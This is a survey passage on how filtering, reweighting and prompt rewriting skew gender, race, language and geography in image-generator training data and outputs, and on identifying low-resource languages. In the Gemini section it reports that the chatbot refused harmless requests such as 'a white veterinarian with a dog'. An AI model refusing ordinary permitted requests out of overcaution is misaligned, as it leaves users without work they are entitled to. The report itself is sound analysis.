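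The pool has no records of who is in a picture, so the researchers had to estimate this by searching captions for identity words, running face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images, and looking up where websites were hosted. About 11,000 of the sampled images contained exactly one face.

| Comparison | Kept more often | Kept less often |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the caption | English, 48% | All others, about 20% |
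| Faces | Men, 28% | Women, 25% |
| Faces of people in their forties | Men, 28% | Women, 20% |
| Country where the site is hosted | India, 43% | Japan, 10% |
| Type of site | Stock photos, 65% | Social networks, 15% |

The 20% follows from the other figures. English captions made up 35.5% of the pool, so other captions must have passed the filter at about 20% to bring the overall pass rate to 30%. Filtering therefore raised the English share from 35.5% to about 57%. This is by far the largest shift in the composition of the data, and the obvious cause is that the CLIP model had learned from English text. Hong and colleagues extend the criticism to LAION's non-English pairs, but the effect there may be smaller because LAION scored those pairs with the multilingual model and a lower threshold.

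Language probably also explains part of the differences between countries. Sites hosted in India had the highest rate of any country with enough data, which fits a preference for English but not a simple preference for the West. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and other countries was smaller, though it did not always disappear.

The effect on gender was smaller. By one method of classifying faces, women's share fell from 41% to 38% after filtering. Among children and teenagers, girls passed more often than boys. Groups that were already rare in the pool often passed at lower rates, which Hong and colleagues call *exclusion amplification*. One exception was faces that CLIP associated with Black people, which passed more often than those it associated with white people, although white faces made up two thirds of the total.

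Captions with the words "gay", "lesbian", "transgender" or "homosexual" had some of the lowest pass rates, near 30%. That matches the average for the whole pool, but it is well below the 48% rate for captions in English, the language of these words. Pornographic captions may account for some of the difference. The researchers found 211 sexually explicit captions from sites classed as unsafe for work, and only 11 of them passed. A low pass rate for a word doesn't show what was in the discarded pictures, and C4's blocklist raised the same problem.

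The filter also favoured conventional gender pairings. Captions that contained "career" or "technology" passed at least 10 percentage points more often if they also mentioned a man than if they mentioned a woman. The reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". These comparisons show how the filter changes the sample, but they don't isolate a cause, since some groups may appear more often on sites that write good alt-text.

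### Training on English captions only

A developer who keeps only the English image-caption pairs in Re-LAION loses most of its pictures of South America. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find place names in Re-LAION captions about 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses. South American countries accounted for 1.8% of the places in English captions and 26.4% of those in Spanish captions.

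In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested what models lose when their training data is limited to English captions. At Google DeepMind, they trained models on three versions of a private web collection: only the pairs with English captions, all pairs, and all pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version, showing each model 10 billion pairs. The third version separates the effect of the pictures from that of the languages, because its captions are all in English but its pictures come from around the world.

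| Test | English captions only | All pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Naming household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Naming landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet (mostly Western photographs) | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Matching captions to COCO photographs (mostly Western) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It named household objects correctly in 29.9% of pictures from the poorest homes and 62.4% of pictures from the richest. Training on all pairs, not just the English ones, narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4.

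Filtering for English improved scores on the tests developers used to compare models (lower half of the table), which explains why they kept doing it. Pouget and colleagues found that a model trained first on the global pictures and then briefly on English pairs matched the English-only model on the Western tests and still did better on the others. These models recognise images rather than generate them, so the experiment measures within-group accuracy, not how often each country would appear in generated pictures.

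### Engineers, and the test for amplification

About 10% of the pictures Stable Diffusion generates for the prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" show women, compared with about 25% of the pictures in LAION whose captions mention an engineer. The model seems to have amplified a skew in its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines why a model trained to match its data would do this.

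They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each with each of four prompts. For each occupation they also drew 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned it. Software classified the people in both sets as male or female, and the researchers measured how much further from an even split the generated pictures were:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, this gives 40 − 25, or 15 points. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 12.6 points across all occupations and prompts.

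The explanation is that people tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected. In LAION, 68% of the captions for female mechanics indicated that the mechanic was a woman, while only 30% of those for male mechanics indicated a man. Among pictures of engineers, women were in 40% of those with captions that indicated gender and 10% of those with captions that didn't. A prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions that don't indicate gender. The model should have learned from those captions that 10% of engineers are women, and 10% of the engineers it produced were women.

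Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts.

| What they compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |
| The same, without gender words | 2.1 |

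Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. Using the captions themselves as prompts removed nearly all of it, but the 0.7 understates the amplification because a caption that mentions a woman practically forces the model to draw one. The 2.1 is more informative. The averages also exclude any occupation that leaned male in one set of pictures and female in the other.

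The remaining points could have several causes. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with part of CLIP, which brings in associations from OpenAI's undisclosed data. Image generators also have a setting called guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but vary less, so it may act somewhat like a low temperature in a language model.

The study offers a general test of whether a skew comes from the sample. An auditor compares a group's share in the outputs with its share in the training examples whose captions leave the same details unspecified as the prompt. If the two shares agree, the model has copied its sample. If they still differ when the auditor uses real captions as prompts, the cause is in the model or how it generates pictures. Comparing LAION's engineers with the real workforce is a different test, because a gap there could come from who gets photographed, who writes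 alt-text or which images the CLIP filter keeps.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison from 62 occupations to more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". The researchers used software to label 200 million people in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection. Men made up 42% of them and women 35%, and the rest were unclear or mixed. For each word, the researchers compared the share of women in pictures whose captions used it with the share in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight-line fit between the two shares explained 63–64% of the variation between words.

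That is strong evidence that the skews originate in the data, especially since the two models had trained on parts of LAION-5B and LAION-400M was only a stand-in for it. But it is little evidence of whether the models amplify those skews, because the points would still lie on a straight line if a model exactly doubled every skew in its data. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions in each category were paired with pictures of people who weren't white.

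### Occupations in newer models

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion haven't steadily become more balanced. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 2,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with each of four versions. About half the people would have been men if the pictures had matched US labour statistics for those occupations. Men actually made up 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in XL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. Women are 48% of American scientists but made up between 1% and 18% of the generated ones.

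The averages obscure changes in both directions. Version 3 Medium drew teachers as men in 45% of pictures, compared with about 80% for the three older versions, but its pilots were 98% male, up from 80–88%. Gupta and Brown didn't compare the pictures with training data, so their results can't show whether the improvement came from a different sample or something else.

In a small comparison, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men in 68.5% of its pictures, against 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. The comparison used 100 pictures from a single prompt, and the five occupations were chosen because the Stable Diffusion models had done worst on them, so almost any other model would look better.

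Results for a single model can even conflict. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), which used its own list of occupations, reports that FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs, drew men in 98% of its pictures of high-income jobs. In *BAFIS* (2026), FLUX.1-dev produced women about as often as men or more often, while Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced far more men than women. The choice of occupations and the wording of prompts probably account for much of the disagreement. Seshadri and colleagues had already found that "a portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly women. In Gupta and Brown's tests, the share of men varied more with the wording in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than in version 1.5.

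Prompt wording can also overcorrect for bias. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), when prompts were designed to control for bias, DALL·E 3 showed chief executives and software engineers as women in every picture.

Outsiders can measure only the outputs of the most recent commercial models. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 image systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Its prompts name a nationality or ethnicity, a sex and an occupation, and further sets of prompts omit one of these to show each system's defaults. This design can measure both overall shares and within-group accuracy. To trace a skew to the training sample, researchers would also need the training captions, which neither OpenAI nor Google publishes.

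### Pictures of home, judged in 27 countries

The studies of occupations used software to classify pictures, but *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) used human raters to study places. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion generated pictures of ten common things, including a house, a kitchen, a road and a wedding. Half of the prompts named a country. Then 540 people in 27 countries rated how well the pictures reflected their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent").

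| Raters' country | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 |
| Australia | 2.26 | 3.35 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When the prompt named no country, only the United States and India scored above 3. Naming the country raised the score everywhere, by an average of 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. The models could evidently depict Greek houses better than their default pictures suggested. Most of Greece's low score therefore reflected its low overall share, which a user can correct by adding a word to the prompt. Within-group accuracy was also far from complete, since the average score was only 3.49 even with the country named.

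The ratings don't measure each country's share of the images, though. A plain sandy beach may look right to people in ten countries, and raters in some countries may give higher marks. The researchers approached residents of 88 countries but got enough answers in only 27, most of them in Europe and only one in Africa.

When the prompt named no country, a country's score rose with its population (a correlation of 0.64) but had no relation to its income per head. The researchers suggested that populous countries supply more training pictures. *Where Do Images Come From?*, which later counted place names in captions, gives that idea only weak support. In Re-LAION's English captions, how often a country appeared correlated weakly with its population (0.26) and income per head (0.22), but strongly with the size of its economy (0.84). Across three large collections, the United States, Britain and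 Canada together made up 48% of the identified places, and African countries made up 3.8%.

More than half of Re-LAION's English captions gave no location, and among captions about kitchens the share was 83%. If people name a country mostly when it seems worth mentioning, as they do when they specify that a mechanic is female, then ordinary American kitchens are probably concentrated in the captions without a location. A prompt for "a kitchen" most resembles those captions, so the 48% may understate how strongly the data skew towards North America when the prompt names no country.

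Basu and colleagues then tested prompts that named a country. They generated 250 pictures for each combination of subject and country with Stable Diffusion 1.3 and compared them with LAION pictures that had short captions. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied. Most generated pictures looked like some real picture of the country, but almost none of the real pictures had a generated counterpart. The generated cars for India were old and battered, although the training data included many kinds of Indian cars.

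The training data included varied pictures of Indian cars, but the model kept producing one kind, so by the test from the engineer study, that narrowness is not a simple copy of the sample. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because "photo of a car in India" specifies less than many real captions do. Stable Diffusion reproduced the proportions of men and women in its data fairly well, but not the variety within a country.

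More recent models still show this pattern. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 pictures of ten subjects in 16 named countries with FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion, up to 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how wealthy and well kept each scene looked. It rated pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia poorest, and those of the United States, Britain and Japan richest. Across the models, 77% of the cars in pictures of Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those in pictures of the United States were on paved ones. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of Egypt, 99% of the houses were made of stone.

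No country's pictures covered a wide range of wealth, and FLUX.1-dev's were polished but especially uniform. Gemini's ratings agreed fairly well with those of local people in 14 of the countries, but the researchers couldn't recruit raters in Nigeria, so the Nigerian figures depend on Gemini alone. They also didn't compare the pictures with real roads and houses. The study measures variety and apparent wealth, so it can't show whether people in the 27 countries would now give higher marks.

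### Ten times the pictures for the same gain

How much a country's or a group's small share of the data harms the pictures of it depends on how quickly a model learns from additional examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as animals, foods and aircraft, appeared in five training collections. A picture counted only if both its caption and an image-recognition program indicated the concept. The researchers then tested 34 models, of which 10 were versions of CLIP and 24 were image generators. Performance on a concept rose with the logarithm of its frequency:

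performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pictures)

Suppose b is 10 points and a model recognises a bird with 1,000 training pictures 40% of the time. It would recognise a bird with 10,000 pictures 50% of the time, and one with 100,000 pictures 60% of the time. The first 10-point gain would take 9,000 more pictures, and the second would take another 90,000.

More common things may be easier to recognise, or common concepts may have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check the second possibility, the researchers took a collection of 200 million training pictures, removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures, and trained a new model on the rest. The trend remained, and it also appeared in models trained on entirely artificial pictures and captions. For image generators, the main results measure how attractive the pictures looked rather than how accurate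 they were, but human ratings and scores for how well the pictures matched the prompt showed similar trends.

Because accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of pictures, selection affects a group's share of the data much more than it affects accuracy. In DataComp, about 20% of captions in other languages passed the CLIP filter, compared with 48% of English captions. A group whose captions are all in another language would therefore end up with 58% fewer pictures than an English-speaking group that started with the same number. In the bird example, a loss of that size would lower accuracy by only about 4 points (10 × log₁₀ 2.4). This may be why Pouget and colleagues found gains of only 1 to 6 points from restoring the rest of the world's pictures. The logarithm also makes a gap in accuracy hard to close by collecting more data, since each further 10 points in the bird example would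 require ten times as many pictures.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained recognition models on 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and on a random tenth of them, using the same amount of computing. The larger set had the same skew but ten times as many examples of everything. With the larger set, the error rate on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%, while the error rate for identifying the country of a household photograph fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. The improvement described by the logarithmic rule seems to level off for things that are already common, and the additional data mostly help with rare ones.

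The tenfold increase also narrowed gaps in accuracy between regions and income groups, but it did not change how strongly the models associated occupations with men or women. Meng's identity gives a reason to expect no change, since a larger sample selected in the same way has the same proportions of each group.

Wang and colleagues also found that CLIP filtering still reduced cultural diversity at this scale. They raised seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, from between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data to 1% each, about a thousandfold increase for the rarest. This improved scores for those languages and on the culturally diverse tests, with little loss elsewhere. Changing the mix this way does little harm in a recognition model, because the user supplies the picture, but it could distort the overall shares in an image generator's output.

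## DALL·E 2 and Gemini: company corrections to skewed image sets

LAION's image collection was public, so outsiders could count the people in it. OpenAI kept its image generators' training pictures private, but in 2022 it published a few counts from them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered the data for DALL·E 2, found that the filter had removed more pictures of women than of men, and tried to correct the imbalance. Companies rarely publish before-and-after measurements of their own filters.

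### A filter that removed more women than men

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. To stop it from producing graphic violence or sexual images, OpenAI first trained classifiers to find such pictures, then removed those pictures from the training data. The classifiers started from a few hundred examples of each category. Over several rounds, people improved them by labelling pictures the classifiers had flagged, which revealed false positives, and pictures that closely resembled ones the classifiers had missed.

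OpenAI set the classifiers to miss as few prohibited images as possible, because it is easier to train a model on something later than to remove what it has already learned. As a result, most of the images the filters removed did not violate OpenAI's rules. The removed images made up about 5% of the data, which must be at least 10 million images.

To test the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

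OpenAI suggests two causes. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, even in a collection with equal numbers of both. The classifiers may also have been more likely to flag a harmless picture if it showed a woman. OpenAI didn't measure the two effects separately, but since most of the discarded pictures were harmless, a more precise filter could probably have avoided much of the loss. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened the broad filters for its next model and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against drawing women.

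The word counts don't fully explain why more of the chief executives in the generated pictures were men. If the unfiltered model had drawn men in 80% of those pictures, a filter with the average effect would have raised that only to about 81%. Either the filters skewed training pictures of people who look like executives toward men far more than average, or the model exaggerated a small change in its data. OpenAI gave no counts for the generated pictures, so it is hard to tell which.

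### Weighting the pictures that were left

OpenAI didn't want to restore the sexual pictures it had filtered out, so it gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It illustrates the method with a collection that has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, from which a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. This leaves two cat pictures for every dog picture, so counting each dog picture twice during training restores the balance.

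To avoid having to list every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier. It saw equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and the filtered collections and learned to guess which collection a picture came from. Each picture that had survived the filter then received the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Pictures like it are four times as common in the unfiltered collection as in the filtered one, so the filter must have removed about three quarters of them.

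The reported drops are enough to calculate average weights for the two words. Suppose each word appeared in 100 of every 10,000 captions before filtering, and the drops are changes in this rate.

| Word in caption | Before filtering | After filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" | 100 | 86 | 100/186 = 53.8% | 1.16 | 100 |
| "Man" | 100 | 94 | 100/194 = 51.5% | 1.06 | 100 |

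On average, a picture captioned "woman" needs about 9% more weight than one captioned "man". Individual weights vary much more, because the classifier's input is the picture, not the caption. A picture of a woman on a beach may need a lot of extra weight, and one of a woman at a desk very little.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would recognise every surviving picture as one that passes, so all of them would get the same weight and the skew would remain. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, which could recognise broad kinds of picture but not predict the filter's decision on each one. The weights could then restore the proportion of women without bringing back the sexual pictures. By contrast, weighting GPT-3's filtered pages to match the proportions of the crawl would have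 undone the filter.

With the weights, "woman" was about 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" about 1% more frequent. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports the figures this way, but OpenAI's own sentence swaps the two words, apparently by mistake. After OpenAI trained its filtered model further with the weights, the model's images were much closer to those of the unfiltered model on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a problem.

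Counting 86 pictures as 100 restores the overall share of women, but the model still trains on only 86 pictures, so the correction doesn't recover any of the lost variety. It also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely, because there are none left to weight.

OpenAI also removed near-duplicate pictures, almost a quarter of the data, to stop the model from copying training images. That step removed about five times as many pictures as the filters for sex and violence. In OpenAI's tests, people slightly preferred the resulting pictures, but the company reported no word counts for this step. Removing near-duplicates reduces the share of whatever websites repeat most, and its effect on the representation of different groups of people is unknown.

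The weights restore the proportions of the unfiltered web, not those of the world. OpenAI expected that most of the male skew in its unfiltered model's images of chief executives came from the training data, and it designed the weights to leave that skew in place. It called fixing the original data "a difficult sociotechnical task" and said it was outside the scope of the work.

The same arithmetic could be used to match a different population. Gupta and Brown cite US labour statistics in which women are 31% of chief executives. If women were 15% of the chief executives in a web collection (an invented figure), weights of 2.07 for the women (31/15) and 0.81 for the men (69/85) would make the collection match those statistics. The calculation is easy, but someone has to decide that American chief executives are the right target. OpenAI avoided that decision by using its own unfiltered data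 as the target.

### Changing the prompt instead of the data

A few months after the preview of DALL·E 2 began in April 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender, and it worked "at the system level", outside the image model.

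OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Africa". The system had apparently added these words to the end of the prompt, and the model drew them on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) described the additions as covert.

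Rewriting prompts changes only the overall share p(g) in the formula for what a model produces. That share no longer comes from the training data, because the company decides how often to add each word. The images the model produces for the word "black" or "female" still depend on the same training data, with any stereotypes and gaps it contains.

OpenAI reported that, after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If this compares two percentages, at most 8.3% of users said so before the change, since 12 times any higher share would exceed 100%. This suggests that the original pictures were very uniform. But the figure fits a rise from 1% to 12% as well as one from 8% to 96%, and it doesn't show whether the new mix resembled the world's population, which was the stated aim.

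Starting with DALL·E 3 in October 2023, ChatGPT rewrote each user's request as a longer, more detailed prompt before passing it to the image model. In an early trial, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe people more diversely. OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well they followed its guidelines, using a scale that is meaningful only for comparing them. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewrite by another language model raised it to 77.1. The company launched the version that scored 64.0 because the second rewrite made the system slower and more complicated.

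Rewriting prompts also caused new errors. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes rewrites that added people the user hadn't asked for or gave objects human features. The description of one person could also change how the model drew another. In one test, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the model tended to draw the violinist as Asian too, but calling him African had no such effect. Adding descriptions to prompts therefore doesn't give a company full control over the mix of people in the images.

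### Gemini's German soldiers

Google added pictures of people to its chatbot Gemini at the start of February 2024 and turned them off about three weeks later. MobileSyrup reports that Gemini drew racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and the US Founding Fathers. Others complained that it seemed to refuse to draw white people at all, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

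Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. He didn't say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model or both.

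The first mistake was to apply one target population to every prompt that didn't mention race. A prompt may leave race out because anyone will do, as in "a person walking a dog", or because everybody knows it already, as in "the Founding Fathers", who were white men. A correction based only on missing words can't distinguish between these cases. Captions in LAION also leave out what people take for granted, since people mostly write down a mechanic's gender when it is unexpected.

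For the historical prompts, the web data were probably a better guide than Google's correction, which was meant to remove skew from pictures of football players, for example. Paintings of the Founding Fathers show white men, so a model that copied its sample would have correctly drawn white men.

Such mistakes are especially likely in pictures of groups. Suppose a correction chooses each person's ethnicity at random from four equally likely options, one of them white. A single soldier would be white in a quarter of pictures, but a group of four would all be white in only one picture out of 256, on average.

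Gemini's refusals were a separate fault. Raghavan gives "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a prompt that it should follow. When the user names a group, the model has no skew between groups to correct, and if it refuses, it fails to depict that group.

OpenAI later built a test for historical accuracy, described in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The test uses prompts such as "The founding fathers", where the right answer is known although the prompt doesn't specify it. DALL·E 3 drew the expected people 92% of the time, and 4o image generation, which replaced it in ChatGPT, did so 97% of the time. OpenAI expects the newer model to draw something unhistorical if a user explicitly asks for it.

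### Whom an open prompt should show

There is no agreement on the right default for "a firefighter", even when the prompt is not historical. One position is that pictures should show the world as it is. Gupta and Brown use the US workforce as their standard, by which 8% of the firefighters pictured should be women. Ferreira (2025), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, separates bias in training data from bias in society and argues that a model sometimes depicts bias in society accurately. On this view, a set of pictures with few female firefighters may accurately show an unequal profession, and changing it would hide the inequality.

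The opposing position is that generated pictures don't have to match real statistics, and that repeating today's proportions in millions of pictures helps to preserve them. In 2022, OpenAI's target was to reflect the world's population, which would make about half of the firefighters in its pictures women. By 2023 the company had stopped tying the mix of people to any real population. It said that it had "consciously chosen" to show more diverse groups, and that the result might not match "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

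Realism and an even mix of men and women often require the same correction. Gupta and Brown found that women made up 22% of the social workers Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew, compared with 82% of American social workers, so either aim would require many more women. The two aims conflict for pilots. Women are 9% of American pilots but 12–20% of those drawn by the three older versions of Stable Diffusion, so realism would require fewer women and an even mix would require more.

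Realism also requires choosing which occupation, country and year the images should match. In the figures that Gupta and Brown cite, women are about 20% of American physicists but 75% of psychologists, so no single figure fits every "scientist". Women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of housekeeping cleaners, and the prompt "a cleaner" could mean either. These figures describe one country in one year.

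A third option is to show users the place where they live. OpenAI's 2025 addendum lists this as an eventual goal for prompts that leave the details open. The ratings from 27 countries support the approach, since people found the pictures more familiar when the prompt named their country. But a local default would give users in a fairly uniform country uniform pictures, which the 2022 correction tried to prevent. The approach also depends on how well the model depicts each place.

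All these targets describe sets of pictures, but users often ask for only one. A picture of a single firefighter will show one man or one woman, so it can't be representative whatever the target proportions are. The proportions matter most to people who see many generated pictures, for example in advertising or schoolbooks.

The choice depends on what the picture is for. An illustration for a report on the American fire service should reflect the workforce, while a recruitment poster has good reason not to. Users often don't make the purpose clear in the prompt. A sensible system would follow what the prompt states or implies, use a default only for the rest, and let users see and change that default. OpenAI already offers personalisation settings, but DALL·E 2 users had no chance to object to the words added to their prompts because those words were hidden.

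### Image systems in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's addendum contains the company's most detailed published figures on open prompts. OpenAI generated 20 pictures each for prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor".

| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
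| Prompts that gave both men and women | 35% | 46% |

OpenAI concludes that the newer system is less biased on every measure. Its measures give better scores to more varied image sets, but a more varied set isn't always closer to a particular population. The share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%, and Indians, who are more than a sixth of humanity, made up 2%. The new mix looks more like the United States than like the world. OpenAI says its data don't imply a single correct balance, but one of its measures, entropy, is highest when every group appears equally often.

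The last row shows that 54% of prompts still gave the same gender in all 20 pictures. If every prompt had an independent 79% chance of producing a man each time, only about 1% would have done so. Most of the variation is therefore between prompts. Some nearly always produced men and others nearly always produced women, which the overall figure of 79% does not show.

The male majority in DALL·E 3's images also seems to contradict the early trial, in which the people shown tended to be female. The trial used its users' own prompts and the later test used standard ones, so the prompts may have reversed the result.

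*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), an independent audit, found much stronger defaults in newer systems. It tested the versions of GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available in January 2026. Each model produced 400 pictures for each of four prompts with almost the same meaning, and software classified the faces.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
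|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

These numbers don't match any plausible target population. Whether the target is the world, the user's own country or an ideal mix, about half the people should be female, and that share shouldn't change when "someone" replaces "a human being" in the prompt. The two models are also skewed in opposite directions, so if both learned mainly from the web, the skew probably comes at least partly from each company's choice of data or later training.

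The software classified about 96% of the faces from both models as white, and none of the 1,600 from Gemini as Black. These labels are uncertain. Balestri also measured skin colour directly and found that Gemini's faces were darker on average and more varied than GPT's, although make-up and lighting may explain some of the difference. Even so, the absence of Gemini faces classified as Black is far from the overcorrection of 2024.

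Balestri accessed both models through the companies' APIs, not their chatbots. OpenAI noted with DALL·E 3 that the two routes can have different safeguards, so ChatGPT or Gemini users might see more varied images if the chatbot rewrites their prompts. This could partly explain why OpenAI found 67% white people in its own test of the earlier 4o system, while Balestri found 97% for its successor, though the prompts and classification methods also differed.

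Midjourney's images also still skew towards men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) used it to draw 67 occupations without specifying gender, once by naming the job and once by describing it. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures that named the job and 65.7% of those that described it. With only one picture per occupation and wording, the study can show an overall skew but not the share of men for any particular job.

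OpenAI has since published less about which people its models depict. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how often the systems produce sexual, violent or hateful pictures, among other risks, but contain no figures on gender, race or skin tone. The 2.5 card mentions "rigorous filtering" of the training data but gives no count of what the filters removed, so outsiders can't tell whether they still remove more images of women than of men.

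## Multilingual corpora: what is collected for languages with little web text

When a user writes to a chatbot in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, that choice determines which language the answer should be in. Shona's share of the training data therefore matters less than within-group accuracy, which depends on how much Shona text reached the pretraining corpus and what kind of text it was. Most languages have very little text. *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) describes a corpus extracted from Common Crawl, with text under 1,275 language labels. The 34 largest languages account for 98% of its documents, and 926 languages have fewer than 100 documents each.

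### Telling the languages apart

Developers sort crawled pages with a language identifier, a small program that learns which short strings of letters are typical of each language. Most identifiers choose from a fixed list of languages, and they usually assign a page in an unlisted language to a listed one that looks similar. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found that in mC4, Google's multilingual counterpart to C4, much of the "Shona" text was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, from Ghana.

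Even an accurate identifier struggles with a small language, because the other languages have so many more pages. Suppose a billion crawled pages include 1,000 in the small language. The identifier recognises 95% of those and mistakes only one in every 100,000 other pages for that language. The share of its finds that are correct is then

950 / (950 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) reports that text from a closely related larger language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus.

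Developers have mostly tested language identifiers on clean, professionally translated text. For *CommonLID*, a test on web pages, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 80 volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, to mark which lines were in their own languages. This produced 373,230 lines in 109 languages. *CommonLID* scores eight identifiers from 0 to 100, penalising both missed lines and wrong guesses. All eight did worse on the web text than on the clean text. GlotLID, which covers the most languages of the eight, scored 96.5 on the clean text and 68.6 on the web text, counting only the languages it supports.

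The size of that drop is uncertain. The two tests cover different languages, and every language counts equally in the average, however few lines it has. Polish has only one line, so an identifier that recognises it but also mistakes nine other lines for Polish scores 18 points for that language. That score counts as much as the one for Uzbek, which has 43,189 lines. On the other hand, the volunteers could mark only text that some existing identifier had already assigned to their language, so some had hardly anything to mark, and the test leaves out pages that all of those identifiers had missed.

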